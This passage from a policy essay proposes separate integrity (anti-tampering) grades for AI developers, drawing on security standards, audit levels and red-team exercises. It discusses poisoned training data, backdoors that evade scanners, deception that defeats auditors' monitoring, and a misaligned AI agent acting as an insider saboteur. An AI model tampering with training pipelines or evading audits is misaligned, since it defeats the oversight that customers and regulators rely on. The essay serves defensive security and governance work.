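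The evidence can range from the developer's word, to logs sampled by an outsider, to a training run repeated by someone else. A grade for evidence indicates how far customers can believe a claim, but not whether the safeguards it describes are good. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, that an auditor could in principle conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

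Existing security standards have dealt with versions of these problems, and they disagree about how many numbers to publish.

### Separate ratings and merged ratings

*Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), in place since 2004, has US federal agencies rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. They rate each as low, moderate or high according to how much harm its loss would cause. A high rating means severe or catastrophic harm, which can include loss of life.

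The examples in FIPS 199 show how far confidentiality and integrity ratings can differ. Sensitive investigative files rate high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity. Live sensor data at a power plant supplying a large military installation need no secrecy but rate high for integrity. Information on a public web server rates moderate for integrity and "not applicable" for confidentiality. Only confidentiality can be rated "not applicable", because public information can still do harm if it is false.

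NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems*, known as FIPS 200, then assigns each system the highest of its three ratings, and this single label determines the set of controls the agency starts from. The power plant's control system, which rates moderate for confidentiality and high for the other two, becomes a high-impact system. So does a system holding the investigative files, although its needs are nearly the reverse.

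The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets rules for American national security computers, rejected this method. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) keeps the three ratings separate, which allows 27 combinations instead of three labels. According to the document, separate ratings let an agency choose controls more precisely and leave less to adjust afterwards. It also marks each control with the aim or aims it serves. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map the full SL5 standard to this document, among others, so their standard could adopt CNSS's separate ratings instead of creating new ones.

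Confidentiality and integrity scales need not have the same number of levels. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Protecting Sensitive Compartmented Information Within Information Systems*, an older manual for computers that handle American intelligence, has five protection levels for confidentiality but only three for integrity (basic, medium and high).

IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control systems, comes closest to what an AI standard would need. It rates a system separately on seven requirements, which include system integrity, data confidentiality and control over who may use the system. The ratings run from level 1, protection against casual or accidental misuse, to level 4, protection against skilled, well-funded and highly motivated attackers. A water plant could aim for level 4 on integrity and level 1 on confidentiality. The standards also distinguish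 the level an operator is aiming for from the level it has achieved.

RAND's framework should not adopt the FIPS 200 method of using the highest rating as the overall one. FIPS ratings describe how much harm a breach would do, so using the highest errs towards too much protection. RAND's levels describe how much protection a developer has achieved, so using the highest would overstate the developer's security. The grade would reflect its strongest defence even if an attacker could exploit a weaker one.

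### Grades based on evidence

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades software by the evidence of where it came from. RAND requires SLSA's third build level at SL4. The first three columns below follow SLSA's Build track, and the last gives an illustrative equivalent for a training run.

| Level | Requirement | What it guards against | Equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
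| L0 | None | Nothing | An experiment that nobody will release |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes and poor documentation | A record of the code, data and settings that produced a checkpoint |
| L2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build | The same record, signed by the training platform instead of the engineer who started the run |
| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build | A platform that the people using it cannot alter |

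At L3, a customer would have good reason to believe that a checkpoint came from the recorded code and data. If the data were poisoned, the record would still be accurate, but the model would have a backdoor.

SLSA once had a single scale from 1 to 4, which covered both how a team managed its source code and how it built the software. Version 1.0 dropped the source requirements to focus on builds, and version 1.2 brought them back as a separate track with its own levels. According to SLSA, tracks are meant to recognise progress in one aspect of security "without blocking on an unrelated aspect". New tracks also leave existing levels valid. This is a strong practical argument for adding integrity as a second track beside SL1 to SL5, because a company's existing promise to meet SL3 would keep its meaning.

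Brundage and colleagues grade the audit itself, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how far outsiders can rely on an auditor's conclusions about a company. The costs and dates below are their very uncertain estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon.

| Level | What the auditors get | What could still escape them | Cost and readiness |
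|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months, the ability to question several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000; possible already |
| AAL-2 | Several months, partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, and staff interviews | Problems in parts they did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
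| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to every model and authority to examine any process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

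"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These levels cover safety and security generally rather than grading integrity, but some of the methods apply directly to tampering. At AAL-2, auditors confirm that the company has deployed the same model they tested, which would expose a swap after the final evaluation. At AAL-3, auditors also have cryptographic records of training and can look for training runs that the company did not disclose.

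### The proposal by Banerjee and Aarne

Banerjee and Aarne wrote that integrity had no equivalent of RAND's framework, and they sketched one. They proposed three integrity levels, matched to the attackers that RAND associates with SL3, SL4 and SL5. During development, the requirements would include records of data and model versions, approval by several people and monitoring of insiders. During deployment, a developer might have to prove to users which model and system prompt they are using, and which published behaviour specification the developer trained the model to follow.

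They want one standard for confidentiality and integrity, because competing frameworks would confuse companies. A single standard could still grade the two separately, as FIPS 199 does for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The proposal is an outline that lists what the standard should cover but does not assign measures to levels, so a developer could not yet use it to work out its grade. Its lowest level includes disgruntled employees, but no level covers a chief executive or a misaligned AI agent, although Banerjee and Aarne name such agents as one of their four main threats. The proposal also starts at SL3, so smaller developers have no first step.

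### An illustrative five-step scale

The scale below, INT1 to INT5, illustrates what a fuller version might look like. No standards body has proposed or tested it. It uses RAND's five classes of outside attacker so that it can be easily compared with SL1 to SL5. Each level also specifies an insider and includes the requirements of the levels before it.

| Step | Outsider | Insider | Controls added | Evidence |
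|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT1 | An amateur | A careless employee | Limits on who can edit data, reward models, evaluations and checkpoints; a log of changes | The developer's own records, open to customers on request |
| INT2 | A professional opportunist | An employee who oversteps his authority openly | Signed checkpoints; servers that load only approved models; a second approver for releases and system prompts; retained training data | An outside auditor checks a sample of the records |
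| INT3 | A crime syndicate | One dishonest employee or AI agent acting alone | Two approvers for every change to training data, labels, graders and evaluation settings; different people for different stages; a log that its subjects cannot edit | The auditor picks the samples and reruns evaluations; testers with an employee's login try to plant harmless changes |
| INT4 | An ordinary state operation | Two employees in league, or an executive giving improper orders | An approver outside the chief executive's chain of command; attested training and serving software; signed snapshots; scans of the weights | Auditors with continuous access whom the developer does not pay; repeated government tests |
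| INT5 | A top-priority state operation | A group that includes executives | Training that others can repeat exactly | Independent teams repeat parts of the training on separate hardware |

Copies of the same AI model count as one approver because they may share the same fault. A developer can claim a grade only if every part of the pipeline meets it.

Public text needs separate treatment. If the weakest part determined the whole grade, the web crawl would keep every frontier developer at the lowest level, just as Biba's low-water mark gives every model the integrity of an anonymous web page. Declaring the crawl INT3 would be dishonest, because nobody can certify that a filter catches all poison. A better solution is for the level to cover only what happens inside the developer's systems, with outside data reported on a second line. That line could give the share of outside text that comes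 from sources anyone can edit, and how much planted poison the developer's filters caught in the latest test. The test result would cover only known attacks and would not guarantee protection against new ones.

Nobody could earn INT5 today, because exactly repeatable training at frontier scale still needs research. INT4 is probably out of reach too, since it would need something close to AAL-3. INT4 counts executives as possible attackers, but an auditor at AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. An auditor checking whether the chief executive ordered a secret loyalty can't assume that. A confidentiality grade can usually rely on weaker audits, because the company's leaders seldom have a reason to help a thief.

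### Strong against theft, weak against tampering

A hypothetical developer has earned SL3. Its staff can access the weights only through restricted interfaces, it limits outgoing data, and two people must approve any code that accesses the weights. An assessor applying the illustrative scale might find the following.

| Part of the pipeline | What the developer does | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and release | Signs every file; two people approve each release; an auditor has tested both rules | INT3 |
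| Training code | Two engineers approve each change; an auditor has tested this too | INT3 |
| System prompts | A second person approves each edit | INT2 |
| Fine-tuning examples | Any of 60 staff can edit them alone; a log records the edits | INT1 |
| Preference labels and reward model | The same 60 staff can edit them alone | INT1 |
| Evaluations | One team writes, runs and reports the tests | INT1 |

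The developer's grades are SL3 and INT1. Now compare it with two others. Developer B publishes its weights for anyone to download, so it has no reason to go beyond SL1, but it wants customers to trust its files and has earned INT3. Developer C has done little about either threat. This is what a single combined level would tell a customer:

| Rule for combining | A (SL3, INT1) | B (SL1, INT3) | C (SL1, INT1) |
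|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Take the average | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Take the lowest | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three rules give A and B the same grade. A government worried that a hostile state will steal a model that can design weapons should much prefer A. A bank that wants a model to check payments, and doesn't care who else has a copy, should prefer B. Taking the lowest grade is the most cautious rule, but it gives A no credit for defences that C lacks.

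Combining the grades also weakens the incentive to improve. A could reach INT2 fairly cheaply by keeping its training data and letting an auditor sample its records, and INT3 by adding a second approver for the last three rows and submitting to tests. Under the highest rule, its published level would stay at 3 in both cases. A would do better to spend the money on SL4, which would raise its published level but still leave 60 people able to alter the reward model's data on their own.

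A customer who sees only A's INT1 grade can't tell that its signed checkpoints are well protected, or that the problem lies in three particular datasets. The full table would show this, but publishing it would also show attackers where to start. Banerjee and Aarne want the results of government security tests classified for this reason. One compromise is to publish the two grades and show the table to regulators, insurers and large customers under a confidentiality agreement. The drawback is that ordinary users, who are less able to protect themselves, would see only the grades.

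### Whether a grade can certify that a model is clean

The most serious objection to any integrity grade is that nobody can certify that a model has no backdoor. Even the best scanners miss some backdoors, and an attacker can test a backdoor against the scanner in advance, so a developer at INT3 might still be running a compromised model.

A grade for tampering could not prove that a model has no backdoor, but confidentiality grades have a similar limit. An SL3 rating means that a system can probably thwart certain attackers. It doesn't guarantee that nobody has copied the weights, and a theft could go unnoticed for years. If the rating is still useful because it describes how hard theft would be, a tampering grade can be useful for the same reason.

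A developer can make its weights harder to steal from today onwards, whatever it did last year. But stricter rules on training data do nothing for a model it has already trained, and later versions built on the same pretrained checkpoint would inherit any poison. An integrity grade therefore has to apply to a particular model and its history. A developer that starts keeping good records in 2027 could not claim INT3 for a model it pretrained in 2026 without them, however good its controls had become.

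"INT3" on a product page could easily lead readers to believe that nobody has tampered with the model. It would be clumsier but more accurate to say that one dishonest employee would probably have needed an accomplice to alter it.

### Insiders on a ladder of attackers

RAND's security levels rank attackers by skill and money, but an insider may have little of either. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates at SL3, which is tolerable for theft. For tampering, this grouping would put a junior engineer and a chief executive at the same level, even though the chief executive can overrule the engineer's reviewer.

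CNSS assumes in its baselines that every organisation they cover has insider threats and that sophisticated attackers may already be inside the systems. It makes this assumption at every level, instead of treating insiders as a class of attacker to defeat at one level. It concedes that its baselines provide only minimal protection against these threats.

The illustrative scale takes over this assumption and varies how many people would have to cooperate, and how senior they are. A rough calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that 200 employees can change the training data, and that in any year each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to sabotage it. The chance that at least one of them is willing is:

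1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

If every change needs approval from a randomly chosen colleague who would catch anything malicious, the first attempt at tampering succeeds only if that colleague is also willing to tamper. The chance of that is about 200 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.02 per cent. Requiring a second person's approval appears to make the developer about 900 times safer.

The real gain would be much smaller. Reviewers miss things, a saboteur may be able to pick a careless one, and a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee can try to recruit another. The calculation also fails completely for an executive who can choose the approvers, so the scale puts executives at INT4, where the extra approver has to come from outside their chain of command. At a company whose founder controls the board, however, the founder may be the one who appoints that approver.

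### The cost to research

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the measures they recommend would reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. Nevo adds that companies compete so intensely that one that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same.

The review labour may be cheaper than it sounds. If a developer makes 300 changes a day to training data, labels and graders, and a colleague spends ten minutes reviewing each one, review takes 50 hours a day, or about six full-time people. Their pay is a small sum for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run. The delay is probably a bigger problem. A researcher could not try five variations of a reward function in an afternoon if each one had to wait until the next morning for review.

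SLSA suggests a way around this. Its L0 has no requirements and is meant for test builds that a developer runs on the same machine. An AI company could similarly exempt experiments, provided that no weights, data or code from them enter a model intended for release without going through the full process. The exemption would be easy to abuse, because useful experimental output tends to end up in production, and text written by an experimental model can pass its faults to a later model trained on it. The training platform would therefore have to reject unapproved files automatically.

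The harder controls, such as exactly repeatable training, cost more, so it makes sense to require them only at INT5, where a developer would expect to face a billion-dollar attack. At lower levels, their cost might lead a developer to ignore the scale altogether.

### False comfort

A grade reduces a long argument to a label, and people tend to remember the label. This could do more harm with an integrity grade than with a grade for protection against theft, because customers give more work to a model they trust.

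Developers may also satisfy the wording of the scale without serving its purpose. Two people can approve a file of 5,000 labels in 30 seconds, and the log will show nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". A tester can check whether the approvers read the file by slipping in 20 harmless but obviously wrong labels. An auditor could report the share the approvers caught alongside the grade.

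A grade can also become outdated, since a developer could replace its labelling contractor or retrain its model the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. The Director of Central Intelligence's manual let some systems operate under an interim approval that lasted up to 180 days and could be renewed once. By the end of the second period, an official had to accredit the system and accept any remaining risk, or the system had to stop operating. An integrity grade could expire with each new model and after any unexplained change in the log.

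Buyers could still read too much into INT3. But without an integrity grade, they may wrongly take SL3 as a general sign of good security. A low integrity grade printed beside it would at least alert them to the difference.

### Who would check the grades

A developer that graded itself would be asking its executives to certify that they had not interfered. The intelligence manual barred the people who run a system's security from examining it.

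Private auditors could do much of the examination up to INT3. At AAL-2 they would spend months inside the company and reproduce some of its evaluations for about $1 million, a little over 1 per cent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. Auditors whom the company selects and pays have an incentive to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry, and a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. From AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

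Outside audits would also put the two grades in conflict. AAL-3 requires full access to every model, while RAND's SL4 keeps third parties away from the weights, so a developer could not satisfy both as written. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. A single standard could write this exception into its confidentiality rules, which supports Banerjee and Aarne's preference for keeping both aims in one document.

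Government red teams could test the security measures that auditors only inspect. Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the National Security Agency (NSA), Cyber Command and the CIA, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Banerjee and Aarne would split the testing because few teams are good at both parts. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the developer's systems, while specialist firms would start with some level of access and try to sabotage or subvert a model.

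The precedent for the proposed AI programme is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and critical infrastructure. Defences proved inadequate even against these tools, and the findings led to the creation of the organisation that became Cyber Command. The AI programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. In the third year, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

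In their plan, the attackers would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose advantages round by round until the developer could stop them. This would be especially useful for grading because the round in which the developer first succeeded would show roughly how strong an attacker it could resist. RAND had to estimate this from experts' opinions.

A few exercises would not measure this precisely. An attacking team that succeeds half the time will fail four times in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴), so a year of failed quarterly attacks is weak evidence of strong defences. The exercises are better at finding particular weaknesses. Banerjee and Aarne would also run the model attacks on replica systems to avoid ruining a real training run, though they admit this is less realistic. They don't know how to test poisoning of pretraining data, because the poison has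 to survive all the later training before anyone can tell whether the attack worked.

Miyazono's proposed AI Security Office might go further, because its director would have the power to certify models. Certification would need a published standard so that a company that failed could find out why. The office would also send defensive teams to advise the companies, so it could end up certifying protections it had helped design.

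Banerjee and Aarne propose that NIST write the standard with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing advanced AI. The standard would cover SL3 attackers first, then the other two classes as the technology matured. NIST's guidance would be voluntary, but agencies could refuse to buy models below a given step. This would probably influence companies that want defence contracts and have less effect on those that sell mainly to consumers.

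Governments are not neutral testers either, because the heads of state and military officials who might gain from a secretly loyal model would be in charge of some of the agencies doing the testing. A foreign customer could also reasonably doubt an American certificate for an American model. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues expect government involvement to be necessary, but they also want several independently selected audit teams and suggest some may have to come from other countries.
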